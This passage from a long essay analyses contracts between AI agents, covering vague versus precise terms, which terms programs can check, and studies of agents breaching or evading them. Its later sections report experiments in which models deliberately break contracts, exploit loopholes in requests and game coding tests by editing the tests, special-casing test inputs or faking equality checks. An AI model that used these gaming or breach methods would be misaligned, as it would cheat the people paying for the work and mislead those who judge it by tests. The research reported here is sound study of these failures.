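- The number of providers who now get a better-fitting level is proportional to t. The gain from each is at most proportional to t², because near the ideal level a miss half as large does about a quarter of the harm. The total gain is therefore at most proportional to t³.
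- The contract must now distinguish actions in the lower half of the gap from actions in the upper half. The number of such pairs, and so the cost, is proportional to t².

Each time the gap halves, the gain from splitting it falls to an eighth and the cost to a quarter. If one split gains $80 and costs $20, a split at half that size gains $10 and costs $5. The next gains $1.25 and costs $1.25, and the one after that gains about $0.16 and costs $0.31. Cheaper drafting lets the drafter go further before stopping, but another level always eventually costs more than it gains.

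Back-end costs don't limit the number of coverage levels a contract offers. To enforce 80% coverage, the client needs evidence that separates 80% from every lower level the provider might prefer. That evidence costs the same whether or not the contract also sets a price for 81%. Adding a level doesn't raise the back-end cost of the others, so the client may as well offer a continuous scale. Like production costs, back-end costs reduce how much coverage the client buys and how much it pays. The scale stays continuous even when back-end costs are large, unless they leave the client wanting only the highest or lowest level. When a deal has both kinds of cost, the front-end cost keeps the number of levels finite.

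Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, explains the result differently. He says that an eleventh grade of performance must be distinguished from all the grades near it, so that the number of distinctions grows with the square of the number of grades. This is easy to picture, but the square in the paper is of the width of the gap. With a constant cost κ per distinction and K evenly spaced levels on a scale from 0 to 1, the total front-end cost is

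(κ/2) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

which never reaches κ/2. The third level uses up half of that maximum, and the eleventh about 1%. So extra levels become cheaper, not dearer, as the contract grows. They stop being worthwhile because their benefit shrinks even faster.

For a simple procurement contract, Corrao and colleagues find that the best number of levels is within one of

1 + β² / (12ακ)

where β measures how fast extra effort becomes more costly and α how much contractors differ in productivity. If α and β are both 1 and κ is 1/32, the buyer offers four levels. The value of effort to the buyer doesn't appear in the formula, and Corrao and colleagues use this to explain why billion-dollar contracts can be as vague as small ones. But that explanation covers only deals in which effort becomes more valuable and nothing else changes. If every benefit and cost except drafting grew tenfold, β²/α would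 grow tenfold too, and the buyer would offer 27 or 28 levels. Ten identical deals that share one template have the same effect, much as reuse favours rules in Kaplow's model.

A coarse contract isn't necessarily vague, though the paper also treats the two as the same and compares a coarse contract's gaps to phrases like "best efforts". The car rental company Europcar charges nothing for a bumper dent under 2 cm on a small car, £542 for one between 2 and 5 cm, £694 up to 15 cm, and £738 beyond that. This contract is coarse, but it consists entirely of rules. The paper's model explains why drafters don't price every centimetre, but Scott and Triantis better explain why parties sometimes add a phrase for somebody else to interpret later.

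### Learning from what people do first

A vague term can also help when the drafter doesn't know what good performance costs. Kotowski and colleagues model a regulator that announces a standard, watches how firms respond, and only then fixes the requirement. In their banking example, extra capital in a bank is worth 0.5 to society and costs the bank either 0.1 or 1. Each bank knows its own cost, but nobody knows what share of banks have low costs, and the regulator must treat all banks alike. If the regulator fixes a rule in advance, it has to rely on the average cost of 0.55. Since that exceeds the benefit of 0.5, the regulator requires no extra capital and gains nothing.

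Under the standard, the low-cost banks raise capital straight away and the high-cost banks wait. If more than 55% of banks have raised capital, the regulator requires every bank to do so. Otherwise, it requires none to. Banks that guessed wrong pay 0.05 to adjust. After these payments, the average gain is 0.076 per bank.

This works because no single bank can influence the result. With only one bank, a low-cost bank has a reason to hold back and look like a high-cost one, so the regulator can no longer tell its type from its first move. When adjustment is expensive, the bank can do nothing and rely on the regulator to decide that forcing a change isn't worth the cost. In that case, a rule is better if the bank probably has low costs. At moderate adjustment costs, a standard can still do better. The bank starts with high capital, the regulator sets a lax requirement, and only a high-cost bank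 finds it worthwhile to reduce its capital.

A marketplace with thousands of independent provider agents resembles the case of many banks. Its operator could ask for "reasonable coverage", see how many suppliers providers include in the first month, and then set a figure. Two agents with a weekly contract are closer to the case of a single bank. A provider that expects its client to learn from the first few reports has a reason to include few suppliers in them. A company that runs hundreds of providers under different names has the same incentive, since together they can move the average. The incentive may be stronger than in the model, because the model's regulator wants the best result for everyone, while a client may use what it learns to demand more for the same $200.

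### Whether nearly free drafting makes contracts complete

Rinehart argues that AI agents could write nearly complete contracts because language models can already draft contracts and generate contingencies at negligible extra cost. He adds that they could write clauses for edge cases that people would never think to include. The procurement formula supports the direction of his prediction. Cutting κ from 1/32 to 1/320 raises the number of levels from four to 27 or 28. Another tenfold cut raises it to about 268, which for most purposes is as good as a continuous scale. Some of the human reasons for vagueness may weaken as well. If agents attach forty breach conditions to every offer by default, recipients will no longer take a long list as a sign that the sender expects a dispute.

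Even when a clause is easy to draft, deciding what it should say may still take a lot of work, and the other agent has to read every clause and may object to it. Language models also seldom add contingencies in experiments, so easy drafting doesn't guarantee that agents will add them.

Rinehart himself worries that specifying every contingency may take too much computation. He also suspects that courts would throw out a contract negotiated by two AI agents, because American states forbid non-lawyers to draft legal documents for others. He bases this on cases against LegalZoom, an online legal document service, but those cases are at best indirect evidence about contracts between agents.

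Most seriously, Rinehart expects that data logs, model weights and explanations in ordinary language won't meet legal standards of proof. He cites no rulings, and courts may accept logs more readily than he expects. But if he is right, the problem is worse than a high back-end cost. Corrao and colleagues show that their results hold despite random errors in the evidence, though they assume that the client can always pay some finite price to tell any two actions apart. If a provider's search leaves no record that anyone else can trust, the client can't prove at any price that it covered 76% of suppliers instead of 80%. A clause that bases payment on that difference would then be useless, even if it cost little to write.

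Agents can avoid some of this by agreeing in advance on what counts as proof. Scott and Triantis note that a contract can make payment depend on a specific piece of evidence, such as a signed document. Two agents could agree that a log signed by the supplier's server counts as proof of a visit to its website. This would settle whether the provider visited the site, but not whether it read the prices carefully. Easier drafting will probably make agents' contracts much more detailed about things that leave reliable records, such as delivery times and server visits, but it will probably change how they describe care and judgment much less.

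## Which terms a program can check

A program can check a delivery deadline only by comparing it with a record of the delivery, so somebody has to choose that record and decide who may write it. Suppose the two agents merge their drafts for the price report into one term. The term requires the provider to make a reasonable effort to give an accurate picture of the market, and to deliver a table by 18:00 on Friday with at least 500 rows, each with a working source link and a price no more than seven days old.

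### From a clause to a signed result

Checking starts by splitting the term into predicates, which are separate conditions that are each either met or not. This term has five, and each needs a record:

| Predicate | Record that could settle it | Who writes the record |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery by 18:00 on Friday | Time of the upload | The escrow service |
| At least 500 rows | The delivered file, identified by its hash | The provider |
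| Every link works | The reply from each linked page | The supplier's website |
| No price older than seven days | A dated receipt for each price | The supplier's website |
| Reasonable effort | None that is enough by itself | Nobody |

The provider writes the file, but this does no harm to the row count because the file is what the provider promised.

A program needs more than the name of a record to check a term. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes a system for checking changes to computer networks in which each piece of evidence needs a source, an exact query, a parser with a condition for success, and a rule on how fresh the evidence must be. For the link predicate, the source is the supplier's website, and the query is a request for the address in the row. The condition is that the page loads and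 shows the price, and the freshness rule could require the request within an hour of delivery. Without a freshness rule, a page that the supplier deletes on Monday would count against a provider that delivered on Friday.

The program then tests each predicate and returns "met", "not met" or "no verdict". The parties should agree in advance on how to treat "no verdict". The network system treats missing evidence as failure, which is sensible when a mistake could cut off traffic. For the price report, the same policy would cost the provider $200 whenever a supplier's website crashed at the wrong moment, so the parties may prefer to send such cases to an adjudicator.

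Finally, the program signs the result together with the time and the hashes of the term and the records. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the result since. A wrong result can still have a valid signature, for example if the program counts the header as a row and reports 500 rows instead of 499.

### Where the procedure breaks

A program can't check a term that depends on a fact nobody recorded, such as how carefully the provider read the prices. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes checks for other agents' work. The model must start from a list of the evidence that will be available, and declare a requirement unchecked if nothing on the list can show whether the agent met it. Without these rules, the model may invent a criterion that is easy to test but has little to do with the requirement.

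A check can also fail because the records cover the wrong fact. In the network experiments, 32 of 45 command sequences produced a working network. A method that used only the commands and the immediate replies approved none of the 45, because a router's acceptance of a command doesn't show that the network works. With fresh observations from the routers, the system approved exactly the 32 that worked.

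In other cases the performing agent wrote the record. A provider can put today's date beside a month-old price, and an agent can write "the booking is cancelled" without cancelling anything. *Veritas* therefore gives the final state of a database precedence over the agent's account. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt, which would state the kind of action, the outcome and the time, with hashes of the request and the reply. The provider doesn't hold the service's signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call it never made. But a missing receipt may only mean that the service doesn't issue them, and Figuera concedes that services have no reason to do so today. Receipts also fail if the service colludes with the provider.

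The source of a record can matter even when its content looks right. Zhang and colleagues prepared 27 sets of network evidence that came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record, or had gone stale. A method that judged only the content accepted all 27, while fixed checks of origin and freshness rejected them all. In another test, two language models accepted all 24 sets with defects that those fixed checks didn't cover, such as a summary presented as raw output. A short program caught all 24, but the researchers had written it for the four kinds of defect they planted, so it would probably miss other kinds.

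Finally, a predicate may need judgment however good the records are, as in the dispute over the supplier whose website was down. Some predicates that need judgment look like arithmetic. *Agent Contracts* sets limits on tokens, calls, dollars and seconds, all of which a program can count. It also gives the example of a code reviewer that must correctly identify 80% of the issues. A program can compare a score with 80%, but somebody has to decide what the issues are before the program can calculate the score.

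### Sorting the predicates

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, uses the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Once the parties agree on which event starts the clock and which days are holidays, a program can check the deadline by counting the business days between two timestamps. Deciding whether a conflict is material, meaning important enough to matter, takes judgment. An adviser who recommends a company and owns $200 of its shares has a conflict, but people could disagree about whether it is material.

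A system that enforces this duty can misclassify predicates in two ways. It can over-claim by treating a judgment as checkable. For example, a program might clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all, certifying compliance that nobody has assessed. It can also under-claim by treating a checkable predicate as a judgment, such as by using a language model to compare two dates. Under-claiming wastes money, but people can detect it by counting the model calls. Over-claiming is harder to notice because the verdict looks like any other.

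In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed requirements for agents in three settings and judged that code could enforce 74% of them. The totals were 42 of 51 in customer service, 17 of 18 in an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 in a medical records system. Of the enforceable requirements, 95% needed only simple measures, such as comparing a customer's name with the name on a ticket before cancelling it. The requirements they judged code could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense.

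The 74% figure is probably too high for terms in general. Hong and colleagues chose two of the three settings because they already had verifiable rules, and had language models write the rules for the third. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks they reviewed, 85% stated no verifiable requirements.

A drafter can sometimes make a judgment checkable by narrowing it. One customer-service rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the user's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

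### When models do the sorting

Two agents that write a contract in seconds have no person to sort its predicates into those a program can check and those that need judgment, so they would probably ask a model. Rhodes tested whether models can do this, using 832 predicates from six collections of text. Two collections contained clear cases, one of instructions that a program can verify and the other of open-ended questions about quality. Three more came from the EU AI Act, guidance from the American financial regulator FINRA, and the rules of a working credit agent, and the last was synthetic. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B had to label every predicate as either checkable or needing judgment. The study took about 22,000 model calls, including those that varied the instructions and the wording.

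Rhodes measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of predicates on which two models agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each model uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the 231 predicates from the EU AI Act and FINRA, GPT-4o labeled 41 as checkable and Llama labeled 145. They agreed on 53% of the predicates and would have agreed on 42% by chance, so kappa is only 0.20.

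Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases and from 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. All four models agreed on only 35% of the predicates from the EU AI Act and 48% of those from FINRA.

Some of this disagreement is about how cautious to be. All but two of GPT-4o's 41 checkable predicates were also among Llama's 145, so the two models may rank the predicates similarly and draw the line in different places. If one model were always the more cautious, a designer could simply use that one. The error rates show why this fails:

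| Model | Regulatory text: judgments called checkable | Regulatory text: checkable predicates called judgments | Agent rules: judgments called checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulation and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules. On those rules, all four models leaned towards calling judgments checkable. Rhodes suggests that such rules look mechanical because they name data fields. For example, one rule forbids the agent from setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A program can easily look up the field, but it may be harder to decide whether the customer gave explicit consent.

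The labels also depended on wording. When a template rephrased contested predicates without changing their meaning, GPT-4o reversed 44% of its labels and Opus 33%, compared with 7% and 5% on clear cases. Llama showed no such gap, so instability doesn't explain every model's errors.

### More instructions and a second opinion

The models might have disagreed because the instructions were too brief. To test this, Rhodes added a four-step decision procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The share of predicates without a unanimous label fell from 65% to 34% on the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% on FINRA. On the credit agent's rules it stayed at 33%.

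Greater agreement brought only a modest gain in accuracy. The longer instructions produced unanimous labels for 71 regulatory predicates that had been contested, and 58% of those labels were right. A majority vote under the short instructions had been right for 49%. But about 75% of these predicates were checkable, so always answering "checkable" would have been more accurate than either method. Nearly all the remaining errors were under-claims. With eight different but equally correct worked examples, accuracy on the newly settled predicates rose to 76%, which suggests the result depends heavily on the choice of examples.

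Rhodes also tried testing the checks themselves. A language model wrote a program for each EU AI Act predicate, and the program counted as valid if its verdicts matched those of a reference judge, another language model, on a set of cases. This test can't distinguish predicates a program can check from those that require judgment. Suppose the judge rates any disclosure that contains the word "conflict" as adequate and all others as inadequate. A program that searches for the word will match the judge every time, but nobody has assessed whether the disclosures are adequate.

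The results fit this argument. Programs that matched the judge more closely on one set of cases also matched it more closely on new ones, with agreement rising from 30% to 77%, so the test measured how well a program reproduced the judge. Of the 43 predicates whose programs matched perfectly, 79% were checkable. But for 16 of these, the judge had given the same verdict in every case, so a program that ignored the evidence could have matched it. Among the other 27, 67% were checkable, compared with 62% of all predicates on which the judge's verdict varied. Rhodes concludes that agreement with a judge certifies nothing, but 27 predicates are too few to rule out a modest benefit, so the conclusion rests mainly on the argument about shared mistakes.

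### Testing the check instead of the label

Rhodes's alternative, called COVER, uses the models' agreement only to nominate predicates. If all four models call a predicate checkable, a model writes a check that consists of named facts to read from the record and a rule in code that combines them. COVER admits the predicate only if the check passes these tests:

- The rule does more than repeat a single fact. A check that just returns `disclosure_is_adequate` leaves the whole judgment to whoever fills in that field.
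- The facts come from fields that the agent cannot write. This excludes `customer_consent_logged`, which the credit agent sets itself.
- Changing the value of at least one fact changes the result.
- The result stays the same when a program rewords the record without changing its meaning.

If a check crashes or fails any test, the predicate goes to a judge. The full procedure can also test predicates without a unanimous nomination if the budget allows.

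Rhodes ran COVER on the credit agent's 73 rules, on which the models had made the same mistakes. In the table, precision is the share of admitted predicates that are checkable, and coverage is the share of all checkable predicates that the procedure admits.

| Procedure | Admitted | Wrongly admitted | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 73 | 24 | 67% | 100% |
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 | 83% | 69% |
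| COVER | 20 | 3 | 85% | 35% |

COVER rejected five of the seven predicates that the models had unanimously but wrongly called checkable. But it also halved coverage and was hardly more precise than unanimity alone. On the half of the rules that Rhodes had set aside for confirmation, one of the ten predicates COVER admitted was wrongly admitted, compared with two of 19 under unanimity. Rhodes reports that this result missed the study's target. On regulatory text, where Rhodes did not run COVER's tests, unanimity reached 97% precision but found only 21% of the checkable predicates.

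One remaining weakness is that a model still reads the facts from the record. One check depended on whether `agent_gave_restructuring_advice` was true. The code is simple, but the result depends on what the model classifies as advice. Rhodes had the model read each fact five times and expected its answers to vary more for judgments than for checkable facts, but they were about equally consistent for both. A check can also be sound but incomplete. One of the credit agent's obligations had three parts, and its check covered only one.

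A model may correctly identify a condition that a program can check and still write a poor check for it. In the *Veritas* experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran seven standard coding agents on the same language model and compared the checks they wrote with the official ones. On customer-service tasks, agreement (measured by kappa) ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 depending on the software around the model, and *Veritas* reached 0.79. When the generated checks worked at all, their main mistake was to reject correct work, which in an escrow deal would leave an honest provider unpaid.

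### How far the study reaches

Rhodes's error rates depend on correct labels for which predicates are checkable, and a language model supplied those labels for the regulatory text. In a smaller test, a person sorted 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement between the models was again low (kappa 0.34 to 0.48), but this time all of them leaned towards caution. The evidence is therefore stronger for the models' disagreement than for the finding that they err in opposite directions. For the credit agent, 20 rules mixed checking and judgment, and Rhodes counted them as judgments. Counting them as checkable would leave only four judgments, too few for a reliable error rate.

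The models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and the one reasoning model Rhodes added later had only 14 billion parameters. It called 92% of the judgments in the agent rules checkable. A model that small is weak evidence about the strongest ones, though Rhodes infers that the problem won't disappear with scale. Rhodes also works for a vendor, Confidential Core AI, which may have an interest in showing that companies can't leave this sorting to a model.

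Two agents that write their own contract have an easier task than a firm under regulation, because they can sort the predicates into those a program can check and those that need judgment before signing, and rewrite or drop any they can't agree on. But the parties have an interest in how a predicate is sorted. A provider may prefer a link check to an assessment of accuracy because it expects the link check to be easier to game. If both agents run on similar models, they may also both overlook that a term with a technical-sounding name needs judgment.

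### Sending every criterion to a fast model

One reason to separate checks from judgments is that judgments are slow and expensive. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, make them faster and cheaper with a small model that judges many criteria at once. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question in ordinary language, such as "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?", which the model answers with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The model reads the shared record once and evaluates each question separately, so adding a question doesn't change the other answers.

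Pitis and colleagues trained the model on 394,000 examples with about 321,000 different criteria, all labelled by other models. The 4-billion-parameter version judged 1,000 criteria against a record of about 4,000 tokens in 1.81 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. That is less than two milliseconds per criterion, whereas Rhodes assumed a judge takes seconds. At that speed, sending a date comparison to a model wastes very little time.

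After further training for each task, the model often matched or beat much larger ones. On invented conversations governed by three regulations, it was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5.4. On two regulations left out of that training, it scored 77.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.5%. In a test on 543 dialogues, it caught 95% of those that broke a rule, and 83% of its alarms were correct. The broken rule was always among the three it rated most likely. A larger model did better when given only those three rules than when given all of them.

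The results were less reassuring on 50 real calls about insurance benefits. The trained 4-billion-parameter models judged the rule satisfied in 19% to 26% of violations, usually with high confidence, so a person who reviewed only the uncertain verdicts would miss most of these errors. GPT-5.4 caught more of the violations but raised many more false alarms. Pitis and colleagues advise using their model to monitor and to decide what to escalate, but not to enforce rules by itself. They did not test it against agents trained to fool it.

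This error rate is a good reason to keep deadline arithmetic in code, however cheap the model becomes. The model solves only part of the sorting problem for "reasonable effort". It is designed for questions that are not purely subjective and are specific enough for a human auditor to answer from the record. Somebody still has to turn "reasonable effort" into questions such as "Did the provider retry websites that were down?", and the answers will be useful only if those questions capture the term well.

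### Turning a judgment into a record

The parties can instead agree in advance on who will make a judgment, and have the program check the recorded answer. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family's agent that hires a travel agency's agent. The trip may cost at most €2,000, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10. At signing, both sides agree on a model and a prompt for rating hotels from photos and reviews. The program then only has to compare the recorded rating with 7.

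The agent must attach a mathematical proof to each action that the action keeps within the contract, and a program checks the proof before allowing the action. If the agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel with a rating of 5, the program blocks the booking. Requesting another rating on the same evidence returns the same 5. The program releases the agency's €300 fee from escrow once the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. All of this assumes that the records are accurate and that the rating model's hotel ratings are sensible.

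The client and provider could use the same method for the price report. They could agree on a model and a prompt to score the report's accuracy from 0 to 10, with the $200 released if the score is at least 7. If the provider can run that model on its own drafts, it will know before delivery whether it will be paid. But it can also revise the report until the score reaches 7, even if the prices don't reflect the market accurately.

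## How agents evade or break precise terms

If a provider gets paid once a model rates its report 7 out of 10, it may find it easier to keep revising the report until it gets that score than to survey the market. Most checks allow this kind of shortcut because they test only a few facts about the work, and the client cares about more than those.

### The cheapest action that passes

Take the short rule for the weekly report, which pays $200 for 500 rows, each with a working source link, by 18:00 on Friday. A provider that cares only about profit solves a simple problem:

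choose the action a with the lowest cost c(a) among those with check(a) = 1

Call its choice â, and let a* be the action the client had in mind. If v(a) is what the client gains from an action, the client loses v(a*) − v(â). With invented figures, the provider's options might look like this:

| Action | Cost to provider | Passes the check | Value to client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the market for current prices | $90 | Yes | $260 |
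| Resend last month's table, whose links still work | $1 | Yes | $30 |
| List one supplier's screws in 500 lengths and pack sizes | $3 | Yes | $0 |
| Search the market but stop at 430 rows | $78 | No | $240 |

By resending last month's table, the provider saves $89 and the client loses $230, so together they are $141 worse off than with an honest search. The rule also rejects the 430-row report, which is worth eight times as much to the client as the stale table it accepts.

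Breach, evasion and tampering call for different defences. Sending 430 rows when the term requires 500 is a breach, and anyone who counts the rows can see it. Changing the recorded upload time from Saturday to Friday to hide a late delivery is tampering, because it makes the record false. Supplying 500 genuine links to 500 kinds of screw is evasion, because the record is true and the provider has met the term as written. Better records and signed receipts help against breach and tampering, but not against evasion.

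Experiments on breach, loopholes and test-gaming each provide some evidence of how often real agents behave like this profit-seeking provider.

### Eleven weeks of catering

The best evidence on breach comes from ContractSim, a simulated supply market in which Sajja and Zimmermann tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer with $200 negotiates with a caterer over pizza, pasta and soup, in ordinary language and for up to 50 rounds. The contract then runs for 11 weeks, with payments in odd weeks and deliveries in even weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary and some ingredients spoil or never arrive, but only the caterer sees these problems.

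Each of the nine model pairings negotiated three times in each of six environments, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in a contract. Each contract had to state prices, quantities and payment dates, so a program could compare every week's delivery and payment with what the parties had promised.

The models negotiated well when nothing could go wrong, but less well when something could. In one environment with high uncertainty, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that on average left both sides better off. Contingency clauses could have helped, such as ones that carry a small shortfall over to the next delivery, let the customer deduct its value from the next payment, or allow two portions of pasta in place of one pizza. The models left such clauses out unless the researchers' prompt suggested them. When it did, they wrote more of them, but the contracts were hardly any easier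 to fulfil.

To study performance separately, Sajja and Zimmermann wrote 180 contracts themselves and ran 4,860 games with scripted partners. One of these partners keeps its promises until the other side breaks one, and then stops for good. Against this cooperative partner, the models often broke the contract first:

| Model | First to breach as customer | Gain over a scripted complier | First to breach as supplier | Gain over a scripted complier |
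|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% of games | $3 | 42% of games | $5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | $12 | 16% | −$8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | $22 | 29% | $6 |

As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited until the caterer had delivered everything and then withheld the final payment. The difficulty of fulfilling a contract doesn't explain the breaches, because in the uncertain environments they were about as common when a careful supplier had a 95% chance of fulfilling it as when the chance was 55%.

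Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and classed about 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate, averaged over the three models. Most of Gemini's breaches as supplier were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. These shares are rough because one model labelled everything in a single pass and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as customer had no usable reasoning.

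### What the contracts lacked

No court, penalty or escrow enforced these contracts, and the other side's only remedy for a breach was to stop performing. After the last delivery, the caterer had nothing left to withhold, so the customer could skip the last payment without consequence.

Suppliers face a similar temptation when customers pay early. One of the 180 contracts sets a price of $180 for five identical deliveries, and the customer pays $130 of it by week 3, when the caterer has delivered only once. The other four deliveries need at least $64 of ingredients at the simulation's lowest prices, but only $50 of payments remain. A caterer with no leftover stock therefore gains at least $14 by stopping. The contract defines precisely what the caterer owes and lets it make up one missed delivery in the next delivery week, so a program would report a breach in week 6, after the second miss.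 But the customer can then withhold at most the remaining payments, which are less than the caterer saves on ingredients.

The prompts also affected how often agents broke contracts, because they told the agents simply to maximise their own utility. When the researchers added an instruction not to break the contract first, or a warning that an agent might lose future deals with the same partner if it did, the rate of first breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both additions, customers' results dropped towards those of the scripted complier, and suppliers' profits fell well below the complier's $49. Much of the models' earlier advantage had come from breaking promises. Suppliers may have done worse than the complier because they were too cautious, for example by buying spare ingredients that then spoiled.

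However, a client can't count on the other agent's prompt to include the instruction to keep promises, because that agent's owner writes the prompt and profits if the instruction is missing. The warning about future deals is more promising because a marketplace could make it true, but the experiment tested only the warning, not a real series of deals.

The breach rates also vary with details that shouldn't matter. Sajja and Zimmermann retold one catering environment as hotel cleaning and as AI hosting, keeping the underlying game but using larger sums of money. Across both roles and all the scripted partners, Claude Opus 5 was first to breach in 32% of catering games, 44% of cleaning games and 57% of hosting games. The percentages are therefore better evidence that agents with a profit goal breach than of how often they would breach in other settings.

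### Giving one ring

An agent can also evade a term by finding a reading that the words allow but the other side didn't intend. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tests whether models do this on purpose. In one scenario, the model owns gold rings and must keep as many as it can while complying with the user's requests. The user asks for "some gold rings". Giving one ring arguably complies, but the user almost certainly wants more.

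Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. It did so whether it owned ten objects or 10,000, and whether they were cheap or expensive. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly. Both models answered "more than one" every time when asked separately what the user wanted, so they hadn't misunderstood the request. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and most of the other models usually gave away more than one object.

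Another test used card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read two ways depending on where the brackets go. Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always read it the same way would score 50 on average, and one that always chose the more profitable reading would score 100. The larger models scored above 50, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet highest, but all fell far short of 100. The results of a tax-law version are harder to interpret because many models reasoned that the government would prefer people to pay less tax, so choosing the lower rate didn't conflict with the intent they inferred.

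These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The setup still resembles agent commerce, where a provider also has its own goal and must comply with someone else's wording. The results suggest that making the purpose clearer won't always help, since some models inferred it correctly but acted on the other reading.

### Passing tests without doing the task

The largest body of evidence on evasion comes from software, because programmers routinely use automated tests to judge whether code works. An agent that games the tests is hard to distinguish from one that solves the problem, since both pass.

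Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software, and changed the tests to contradict the written task. For instance, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The agents were told to follow the written task over the tests and to stop if the two conflicted. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions.

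GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered repair tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the short problems altered in the same way. Its methods, like those of the other models, fell into four groups:

- editing the tests, despite an instruction not to
- returning an object that claims to be equal to whatever the test compares it with
- counting how often the test has called a function, and changing the answer accordingly
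- recognising the exact test case and returning the expected answer for it

The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly relied on editing the tests, which is tampering. The other methods pass the tests without changing them. A client that paid on the test results alone would have paid in every case.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tasks that an honest agent can complete. They gave coding agents 30 systems to build, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests try each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features, and require nothing that the specification doesn't already demand. The measure is the gap

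Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs and their answers.

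Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, their term for gaming. That is too broad, because an agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to make them work together also produces a gap. The difference between gaming and honest failure may explain why the two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results for capable models. In *SpecBench*, the stronger models had smaller gaps, probably in part because they are better at building large systems. In *ImpossibleBench*, where skill can't produce an honest pass, the stronger models generally cheated more. The client loses the same amount whether the gap comes from gaming or from lack of skill, but a penalty can discourage only the gaming.

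### Adding detail to a crude rule

If 500 rows of screws satisfy the rule, the client may be able to write a more complex rule instead of switching to a standard. Kaplow argued that a rule's crudeness often doesn't show that a standard is needed. People who complain that rules are crude tend to compare a simple rule with a complex standard, when they could compare the standard with a complex rule. A drafter could in principle list beforehand everything an adjudicator would consider under the standard. Diver's tables for pilots are an example of such a rule.

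Adding detail can backfire when the provider looks for the cheapest way to pass. Suppose the client adds a condition that no price may be more than seven days old. Last month's table now fails, so the provider switches to the next cheapest option that passes, the list of screws. This costs the provider $2 more, and the client gets nothing of value instead of a stale table worth $30. A new condition helps only if the next evasion is more useful to the client than the old one, or if every remaining evasion costs at least as much as the honest work, which is $90 here.

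The client might next limit the report to 25 rows per supplier. That blocks the screws, but it also rules out an accurate report on a market where one supplier sells a third of everything. The provider can still take 25 rows from the clearance page of each of 20 suppliers. The drafter has to anticipate every low-effort way to satisfy the rule, while the provider needs to find only one and can read the finished rule first.

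Gaps are larger in big projects, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so a drafter who writes one condition per feature covers a smaller share of what can go wrong as the project grows.

Detailed rules work best when the client can name exactly what it wants. Suppose a rule requires 500 rows giving the current prices of 25 named products at 20 named suppliers, with a signed receipt for each price. An agent can pass almost only by fetching those prices. But the client must already know which suppliers matter, and it may be paying the agent partly to find that out. The rule would also leave out a cheap new supplier that entered the market after the rule was written.

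### Instructions and a way to say no

Stricter wording greatly reduced cheating in some of the *ImpossibleBench* experiments. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% when told to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. But on the repair tasks, a similar change only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

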